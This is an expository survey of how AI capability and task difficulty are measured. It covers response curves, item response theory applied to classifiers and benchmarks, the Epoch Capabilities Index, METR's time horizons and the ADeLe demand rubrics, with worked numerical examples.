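A hard task can look easy if its difficulty is measured only by program length. A program that contains the rules of Go and examines every possible continuation is short and plays perfectly, but no computer could finish running it. Hernández-Orallo therefore also gives a version of the measure that adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, as Levin's Kt does. In the 2017 book, he describes difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy.

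### Two response curves

A tester who knows the tasks' difficulties can calculate how well an agent does at each level. A plot of these results against difficulty is the *agent response curve*. The overall score is

Ψ(π) = Σ w(h) · Ψ_h(π), summed over every level h

Here Ψ_h(π) is the agent's average performance at level h, counting 1 for each task it passes and 0 for each it fails, and w(h) is the weight of that level. The C-test's score has the same form, which is why Hernández-Orallo considers this its natural generalisation to interactive tasks. Suppose two agents take a test with six levels:

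| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 3, so the areas under the two curves are equal. The agents tie if all levels count equally, but not under other weights:

| Weights, rescaled to add up to 1 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
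| Proportional to difficulty | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Halving with each level | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Hernández-Orallo accepts that which agent is better depends on what the tester cares about. The curves at least show why the agents' order changes, which a single average would hide. In *From Tasks to Tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) quotes the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1927 distinction between the "area" of a person's successes and their "altitude", the difficulty at which the person reaches a given success rate. A and B have equal areas, but for a success rate of one half, B's altitude is 4 and A's is about 3.3.

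A later article, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separates an agent's capability from its generality, which depends on how that capability is distributed over levels of difficulty. Some very specialised agents have high capability but low generality.

### The choices that remain

Infinitely many tasks can have the same difficulty. For example, adding rooms to the maze doesn't change its difficulty as long as turning left still works. A tester therefore can't give equal weight to every task at a given difficulty level. Hernández-Orallo weights them by 2^−K(μ), rescaled within each level, so the weights again depend on the choice of reference machine. If a maze and a card game are equally difficult, and A passes only the maze while B passes only the card game, their scores at that level depend on these weights. Someone could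 even design a reference machine, as Hibbard did, to give one task nearly all the weight at its level.

The choice of reference machine still distorts scores less here than in Υ. Trivial and impossible tasks fall at the two extremes of the scale, where they cannot dominate the middle levels. A ten-bit shift between machines can change a weight in Υ about a thousandfold, but here it might only move a task from level 40 to level 50.

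A tester can also start from the solutions. There are finitely many policies of any given length, so the tester can give them equal weight and then choose tasks that each policy solves. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) calls this approach policy-general intelligence. Under this approach, some agents can be better than others in general, which is impossible under the conditions of the no-free-lunch theorems. But each policy may solve many tasks, and the tester must still decide how to weight those tasks.

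How much weight each difficulty level gets is a separate choice. Hernández-Orallo thinks hard levels should count at least as much as easy ones, but giving infinitely many levels the same weight works only if every agent's curve eventually falls to zero. Every curve does if a task's difficulty is only the length of its shortest solution. For example, an agent that is an 80-bit program can't pass a task of difficulty 81, because then the task would have an 80-bit solution and a difficulty of at most 80.

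This argument fails once running time counts, since a short program that runs long enough may pass tasks of any difficulty. The tester then has to limit the running time, give less weight to high levels or set a maximum level. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a maximum of 200 would be more than enough, because searching through policies of 200 bits is very hard without prior knowledge. That limit is less safe for systems that have learned a lot before the test.

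Υ also assigns weights to difficulty levels, though nobody chose them directly. If K(μ) serves as the difficulty, the total weight of a level depends on how many programs have the corresponding length, so the way the programming language encodes programs determines how quickly weight falls as tasks get harder. With one program of each length, every extra bit halves the total. If programs consist of four-bit symbols, with one of the 16 symbols reserved to mark the end, each extra symbol lowers the total by only a sixteenth.

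Reporting a separate score for each ability doesn't avoid these choices. Hernández-Orallo (2017) concludes in *General Intelligence* that any classification of tasks into abilities needs further criteria and is therefore arbitrary in some way. Combining tasks doesn't necessarily help either. According to *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, one can keep combining them forever without reaching a more general task.

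Calculating difficulty also takes a lot of computation. In the 2019 article, Hernández-Orallo used tiny worlds based on cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to simple rules, so that he could examine every policy up to a certain size. Larger worlds have far too many policies to list. He tested whether scores on different tasks correlate less strongly among more able agents, as Spearman had found among people, but did not find this pattern. In the note on the C-test, he argues that testers should do the hard work once, when they design the test, instead of making every agent take thousands of useless tasks.

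### When a universal test is worth the effort

A universal test also has to present its tasks in a way that the subject can take in. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call a combination of timing and resolution a configuration, θ, and define the score of an agent π on a class of tasks M as the best it achieves under any configuration:

U(π, M) = the largest score of π on M among all configurations θ

Timing covers how long the subject sees the information and how long it has to respond. A chimpanzee called Ayumu could note the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 in 60 milliseconds, too short a time for many people to locate even one. Plants respond much more slowly than animals. Resolution matters because a signal can carry different information at different scales. Dolphins use whistles to communicate and clicks to locate objects. Testing every combination of 20 display times, 20 response times and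 20 resolutions, at ten minutes each, would take about eight weeks without a break.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expect this kind of search to underestimate the subject, because the best configuration may be untried. They also warn that a long search may train the subject and so raise its score. Luck can also raise the score if the sessions are short. Suppose an agent's true average is 0 in every configuration and its results have a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 100 results will then typically be about 0.25. Repeating the test in the winning configuration would correct for luck but not for training.

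Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe five levels of universality, according to what the examiner knows beforehand:

| Level | What the examiner does not know |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing is missing |
| 2 | The right timing and resolution |
| 3 | Also the channel of communication |
| 4 | Also what the subject finds rewarding |
| 5 | Also what or where the subject is |

At level 5, an examiner might test single insects and miss an ability that only the swarm has. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a fully universal test, able to assess all natural and artificial agents in a reasonable time, is "just a theoretical idea". They think testing is more feasible in simple environments and when the examiner already knows part of what is needed. They expect a growing need for such tests in games and social networks, where people may meet agents of unknown intelligence.

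In *Universal Tests* (2017), another chapter of his book, Hernández-Orallo recommends such tests for completely anonymous subjects, and for disproving false claims about how tasks relate to abilities in general. He considers them very inefficient for humans, animals and machines whose workings are known. He compares tests to thermometers. A medical thermometer would melt in lava, so measuring a volcano's temperature takes a different instrument, but both instruments measure the same physical quantity. Tests for different subjects can likewise share a scale if someone can calibrate them against each other. That requires tasks whose difficulties are known on one scale, or subjects who can take both tests.

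## 2016–2026: Estimating ability and difficulty from tables of results

Statisticians developed *item response theory* (IRT), which schools can use to compare students who sat different exams. It starts from a table of who passed which question and estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. AI researchers produce such tables whenever they run many systems on the same benchmark, so they can use IRT without calculating the complexity of anything. But under IRT an item's difficulty depends on who took the test, whereas Hernández-Orallo had derived it from the item's simplest solution.

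### The logistic formula

In a common version of IRT, the probability that a subject passes an item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the subject's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply success depends on ability. A subject whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If θ is 1, b is 0 and a is 2, then P = 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The table gives the probabilities for three items of difficulty 0.

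| Ability θ | a = 2 | a = 0.5 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The first item separates weak subjects from strong ones well and the second does so poorly. On the third, stronger subjects do worse.

Since none of these numbers is known beforehand, a standard method estimates the abilities and the item values a and b in turn. It starts with rough abilities, such as each subject's number of correct answers, and finds the values of a and b that best explain the results. It then holds a and b fixed, estimates the abilities again, and repeats. Two subjects with the same number of correct answers can end up with different abilities, because passing a more discriminating item counts for more.

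### Items that better systems fail

In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues applied IRT to classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into classes. They treated 128 classifiers from 15 families of methods as the subjects and each example in a dataset as an item. They deliberately corrupted 10% of one dataset, which consisted of 200 artificial points in three classes.

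Twenty of the 200 items had negative estimated discrimination, and these were exactly the corrupted ones. For one of them, with discrimination a = −1.57 and difficulty b = −1.0, the fitted formula gives a classifier of ability −2 an 83% chance of success and one of ability 1 only a 4% chance. A good classifier learns the true pattern and so disagrees with a wrong label, while a poor one may match it by accident.

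The researchers had also added an artificial classifier that copied the answer key, including its wrong labels. Although it made no mistakes against the key, many other classifiers received higher ability estimates. On items with negative discrimination, a correct answer lowers the estimated ability, so the artificial classifier was penalized for matching the key on all of them. It ranked first once the researchers removed those items.

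*β³-IRT* (2019) later supported the link with bad labels. In its experiments with a related model, most items with negative discrimination had incorrect labels, and no items had negative discrimination when the data contained no errors. The method can detect incorrect labels only if the classifiers learned from data with very few errors, since bad training data distorts all their abilities. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) suggests that datasets with many negative-discrimination items may make poor benchmarks.

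Deleting these items isn't always safe, though. In a set of 270 heart patients with no added errors, negative discrimination usually appeared for patients who resembled those in the other class. Some may have had wrong labels and others may have been unusual, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues could not tell which. The risk is worse for a universal test, because if a new kind of system solved items that the best existing systems fail, this procedure could lower its score or remove the items on which it excelled.

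The heart data also show that a ranking can depend on the mix of item difficulties. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar known patients, was the best of nine classifiers on items of low and medium difficulty but second-worst on the hardest. A random forest did best on the hardest items, getting 83% correct, but a neural network had the highest overall accuracy.

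### Atari agents and generality

Item response theory describes items with two numbers, difficulty and discrimination, but subjects with only one, ability. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) added a second number for subjects, *generality*, which is high when an agent is consistently good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones. The journal version, *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, applies all four numbers to agents that play Atari 2600 games and to entrants in the General Video Game AI competition.

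The generality metric of 2021 develops this idea and separates generality from capability. For example, agents A and B from the earlier six-level test have equal areas under their response curves. If each curve gives the chance that the agent's limit lies at or above a given level, the average limit is 3 for both agents, but the standard deviation is 1.26 levels for A and 2.41 for B. If generality is the reciprocal of the standard deviation, it is 0.79 for A and 0.42 for B.

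Generality in this sense is narrower than the word suggests. An agent that always passes the easiest level and never passes another has no spread, so it is perfectly general and almost useless. Measured generality also depends on whose results are used to set the difficulties. A computer that multiplies ten-digit numbers but cannot read distorted letters looks erratic if the difficulties come from people, who find the first task hard and the second easy. If they came from similar computers, the order of difficulty would be reversed and the same machine would look consistent.

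### When estimates survive a change of sample

IRT's main attraction is the claim that its estimates do not depend on which items or subjects a tester samples. This follows from the formula, in which the odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal exp(a(θ − b)). Suppose two systems have abilities of 2 and 1, and a is 1 for every item. On an item of difficulty 0 they succeed 88% and 73% of the time, and on one of difficulty 4 they succeed 12% and 5% of the time. On both items the stronger system's odds are about 2.7 times the weaker one's, because b cancels out. An easy test and a hard test would therefore give the same gap, apart from random error. Similarly, θ cancels out when a tester compares two items, so the subjects can be weak or strong.

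It works only if a single ability explains the results. Suppose agent A now passes 90% of a set of mazes and 30% of a set of card games, while B passes 50% and 60%. A's odds are nine times B's in the mazes but less than a third of B's in the card games. If a is positive, no pair of ability values can produce both ratios. A program will still fit the formula and estimate an ability for each agent, but which agent ranks higher will depend on how many mazes and card games the table contains, as it did with a weighted average.

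The difficulty estimates become unreliable for the same reason. If most agents in the population are like A, mazes look easy and card games look hard, and the order reverses if most are like B.

*Factor analysis* is a method for finding a few hidden quantities that account for the correlations between tests. It can show how well a single number summarizes the scores. If three tests all correlate at 0.8 with each other, a single component accounts for about 87% of the variance in their scores. Language models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a general factor is an attractive summary of them.

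However, the share of variance the factor explains depends on which models are included. Suppose half the models in a study are small and average 20 points on each of two tests, while the other half are large and average 80. Within each half, the standard deviation on each test is 10 points and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all the models, the tests still correlate at 0.9. The resulting factor would help predict the scores of a new model of either size, but it would mainly reflect size and would not help determine which of two large models is better.

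Many language models are also related to one another, because developers train them on overlapping text and build new versions from old ones. A hundred models may therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations. If five base models each have twenty close variants, a table with a hundred rows mostly records the strengths and weaknesses of five systems. A general factor found in such a table describes the models that developers chose to build and doesn't establish that a general factor exists across machines in general.

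### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies IRT to whole benchmarks rather than single questions. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score of m on b = 1/(1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

In mid-2026, the index combined 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, but the scores of models tested on the same two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other. These overlaps can therefore link an old model, tested only on benchmarks that are now too easy, to a new one tested only on hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the common scale to estimate trends and look for sudden accelerations in progress.

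The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's brief of November 11, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the distance between the two anchors. It would be wrong to call it 16% more capable than GPT-5, because that percentage depends on the anchor values. With anchors of 0 and 100, the same results would have put GPT-5 at 100 and Fable 5.2 at 220.

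An ECI value translates into an expected score only for a particular benchmark. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. The last row of this table applies the formula to an ECI value of 174.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

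ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty better, but at 174 it has almost nothing left to measure.

The fitted slopes also act as weights. For a model whose capability is near 145.4, the formula implies that a result on ARC-AGI carries about seven times as much information as one on WeirdML, if the two are equally noisy. The benchmarks that agree best with the common trend therefore tend to influence it most. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because if most of them test programming and mathematics, a model that excels at those will have a high "general" capability.

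A comparison of three models shows how much this can matter. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index and had a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks. A user choosing a model to write software would therefore do better to ignore the overall ranking. The scores also change as Epoch AI updates its data, and by November GPT-6 Astra stood at 169.

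A high value on a capability index does not guarantee good results outside the benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. This evidence comes from one workplace, but it bears on whether people can generalise from index values to performance on other tasks.

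### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

In the formula given by METR (2026), a model with horizon h passes a task of human length t with probability

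P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the IRT formula with log t in place of difficulty and log h in place of ability. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model should pass 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the task, who take longer than someone already familiar with the project.

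The formula averages out large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on an early version of the test. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, with several attempts by each model at each task. If the attempts were independent and the usual formula were right, the attempts would be all passes or all failures for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share was 83%, partly because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian also concluded that ability and difficulty together don't fully describe how a model performs on a task, and added a term for the remaining correlation between attempts.

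Next they estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for this flat stretch gave better point estimates on all twelve measures of how well the formula predicted results on unseen tasks. The largest changes were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

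When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities without converting them to time, the result almost matched METR's original chart. So the chart may be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The standard formula can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours but occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell to 9 hours. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which can push the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks, and removing them makes the curve steeper. The task length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time rose, as it should when results improve, almost doubling to over 2 hours.

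### Changing the tasks

METR's horizon is an average over a particular collection of tasks, and METR has to decide how much each one counts. The tasks come in families of up to 20 similar ones. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the size of its family, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a task in a family of its own. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally, which would make that factor 16, and weighting all families equally, which would make it 1.

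In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or opportunities to cheat. The estimates changed as follows, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
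| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven models kept their order, but the distances between them changed greatly. GPT-5's horizon rose from 16 to 59 times that of the later GPT-4 version. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a small extent to new testing software. The unchanged order is reassuring but weak evidence of robustness, because the two collections share many tasks and these models differ widely in ability.

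A handful of tasks can matter even more for the strongest models. METR recalculated its results without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the collection. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to just over 7 hours, almost entirely because it had done very well on five public AI research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's original estimate. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of any choice of formula.

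The human times are uncertain too. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with different assumptions about these times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate, and could arise if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

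Benchmark designers also deliberately change the mix of tasks when they replace items that current systems solve easily. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, point out that this leaves unclear how new systems would do on the original mix. A system that passes 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones scores 84% if four fifths of the items are easy, and 51% if four fifths are hard. Comparing systems at each level of difficulty separates a change in the system from a change in the test, but difficulty must be measured on the same scale in both versions.

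METR faced this problem in 2026 as models outgrew its tasks. It had warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, and in November it published results on an expanded collection. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Old and new horizons are comparable only if an hour of human work means the same thing in both collections, and Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that nothing guarantees this. Longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, where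 horizons rise quickly with little gain in ability, or a steep one, where horizons rise slowly despite large gains in ability.

The time a person takes is an even less certain guide to a task's difficulty when the quality of the work is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, too. METR can time a person who designs an evaluation, but to calculate a time horizon it must also decide what counts as a pass.

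## 2023–2026: Rating what each task demands and linking the scale to humans

METR describes a task by a single number, the time it takes a person. But one hour-long task may require medical knowledge and another careful reasoning, and a system may have only one of these. Several groups have therefore tried to rate each of a task's demands separately and to estimate a system's ability to meet each one.

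### From measurement layouts to rubrics

An early version was the *measurement layout*, which Burden, Voudouris and colleagues used in 2023. It is a model, built by experts, of how a task's demands and a subject's abilities combine to produce success or failure. Bayesian inference then estimates the abilities from the results. Suppose an agent fails to reach food that stays visible throughout a long maze. This failure might have a probability of 0.8 if the agent is bad at navigation and 0.2 if it only has a poor memory. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the failure raises the probability of bad navigation to 0.8. Results from tasks with other combinations of demands then narrow down the explanation further.

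Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this approach is hard to scale up because experts have to develop the models and annotate the test items. They instead wrote general rubrics and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o apply them to every question. Their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

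Eleven of the 18 rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in books, and *volume* depends on how long a competent person needs to answer it. Ten easy sums marked as a single question have more volume than one easy sum, but they require no more skill at arithmetic. A nineteenth rating, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

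Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three examples per level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate study. To keep the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues also used the rule of thumb that a random sample of 10^l people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who answers a level l question correctly. That is about three people in ten for level 1, three in a thousand for level 3 and three in 100,000 for level 5.

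### One question and one profile

One of the questions, from a benchmark of medical calculations called MedCalcBench, concerns a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it as follows:

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
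| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
| 0 | The other five demands |

A question counts towards a scale only if none of its other demands is rated higher, so this one counts only towards applied sciences. A system that gets it wrong may reason well but not know enough medicine.

To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues calculate the system's success rate at each level of the scale and fit a falling logistic curve. The ability is the area under this curve. If the curve starts near 100%, this is almost the same number as the level at which the curve crosses 50%, the threshold METR uses for its time horizon. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions that counted towards natural sciences, and its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3.

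The 18 abilities make up the system's *ability profile*. In a small example from the study, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The second ability is two levels too low, so Zhou and colleagues predict failure and can identify the cause.

A numerical prediction also requires a rule for combining the abilities. One rule they tried applies the logistic function to each gap between ability and demand, then takes the geometric mean. The gaps here are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Ignoring guessing, their geometric mean is 0.52, or roughly even odds. Taking the lowest value instead gives 0.12. How far a strength can make up for a weakness therefore depends on the rule as well as the profile.

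### Predicting success on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek answered them. To check the ratings, five of the researchers applied the rubrics to 900 sampled questions, 50 per rubric, with three people rating each question. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on after resolving their differences averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues describe this figure once as the same index and once as a rank correlation. The index is fairly lenient, since two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would still score about 0.83.

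For each language model, the researchers then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from the 19 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, and with a small Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions.

The table gives the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The averages give more weight to the stronger language models.

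| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict success only as well as the fine-tuned Llama does, although the forest that uses them trains in 4 seconds and the Llama takes 300 hours. The ratings do better on unfamiliar benchmarks, where their predicted success rates are off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing on those benchmarks. The ratings' advantage is smaller for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, the ratings scored 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks,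 where the fine-tuned Llama scored 0.70.

These results support the ratings more than the profiles, because the forest never uses the 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues also used a simple formula to predict success directly from the profiles, and their best version scored 0.76. Some of the forest's predictive power comes from atypicality, volume and unguessability, which have little to do with ability. With only these three ratings, it scores 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. With only the other 16, it scores 0.83 and 0.73, nearly as high as with all 19.

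Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), an outside group, used those 16 scales in *Scales++* to choose a small, varied sample of questions from a large benchmark and estimate a model's score on the whole benchmark. With 0.25% of the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, the average error was 3.2%. Most earlier methods need the results of many other models to choose a sample, whereas this one needs only the questions.

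### Benchmarks that do not measure what they claim

The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests before any system has taken it. Zhou and colleagues use them to check whether a benchmark is *sensitive*, meaning its questions cover a range of levels of the ability it claims to measure, and *specific*, meaning its questions demand little of other abilities. Many benchmarks fail at least one of these checks.

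A set of civil service exam questions that supposedly measures logical reasoning also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a low score could come from poor comprehension or missing knowledge. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can barely measure improvement. These findings are direct evidence about construct validity, although they depend on the rubrics describing the abilities correctly.

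The profiles of the 15 models also separate changes that an average score would mix together. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The last result is tentative because only about 300 questions tested that ability.

### How far a profile depends on the questions

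An ability profile uses only one system's results. The LessWrong post *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that adding new models does not change a system's scores, whereas it can on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Repeating hard questions does not change the scores either. If a tester included every level-5 science question 500 times, Llama's overall success rate would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

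This protection covers changes in the number of questions at each level, but not changes in what else those questions demand. Suppose a system knows a lot of science but reasons badly. It might correctly answer 80% of level-4 science questions that need little reasoning, but only 30% of those that also need level-4 reasoning. Both kinds count towards the science scale, so replacing one with the other changes the system's estimated knowledge of science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how demands correlate in the set of questions. Questions with only one demand would solve this, but they are rare.

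The correlations also make it hard to tell whether there are 18 separate abilities. The scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two others. A forest that used only six of the 19 ratings scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as well as one that used all 19. The predictions therefore give little reason to prefer 18 scales to six, though someone may still want separate scales to explain a failure.

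Parts of the scales have few or no questions. Llama's science curve has no data below level 2, and very few good questions in the whole collection go beyond level 5. To make every curve eventually fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero. This point carries half the total weight in the fit. If a system answered 80% of questions at every level from 1 to 5, a least-squares fit with this point would put its ability at about 8, although it was never tested above level 5. The abilities above 5 that the study gives for several models are therefore extrapolations.

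The levels also depend on what people wrote in the rubrics. The attention rubric uses a question about who wrote the rules of boxing as an example of level 2 when it has four possible answers, and of level 3 when it has eight and a longer introduction. By the rule of thumb, only a tenth as many people should be able to answer the longer version, which seems very unlikely.

The rater is a further source of error. GPT-4o rated the demands, helped to remove faulty questions, helped to grade the answers and was one of the 15 models tested. Its own success was the easiest to predict, even for the two predictors that did not use its ratings, so self-rating can't be the whole explanation. A more lasting problem is that a rater may overlook a hidden difficulty in a question it cannot solve and rate the question too low. A better rater would then change the demand levels, and so change the measured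 abilities of systems that had stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues expect better raters to improve the predictions, but until someone re-rates the same questions, nobody knows how much the measured abilities would change.

### Calibrating the levels to the world's population

In April 2026, Romero and colleagues tested whether the levels match the intended shares of people. They collected questions with known human success rates from school assessments (PISA and TIMSS), two sets of reasoning tests (ICAR and UK Biobank) and a benchmark called ReliabilityBench. The people who took these tests do not represent humanity, so the team used language models to estimate how the whole world would have done. Each prompt described the question, the group that took it and that group's success rate, and included instructions to allow for factors such as age, schooling and language.

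No one has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as older people, and had them estimate the success rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

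On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments made the ordering of the questions less accurate on the test that most resembles a worldwide comparison.

For each group of scales, Romero and colleagues used the worldwide estimates to calculate a base B, the factor by which the share of successful people falls with each level. Under the original rule of thumb, B is always 10, so success should be 1,000 times rarer at level 4 than at level 1.

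| Scales | Estimated B | How much rarer success becomes from level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | 4,900 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300 times |
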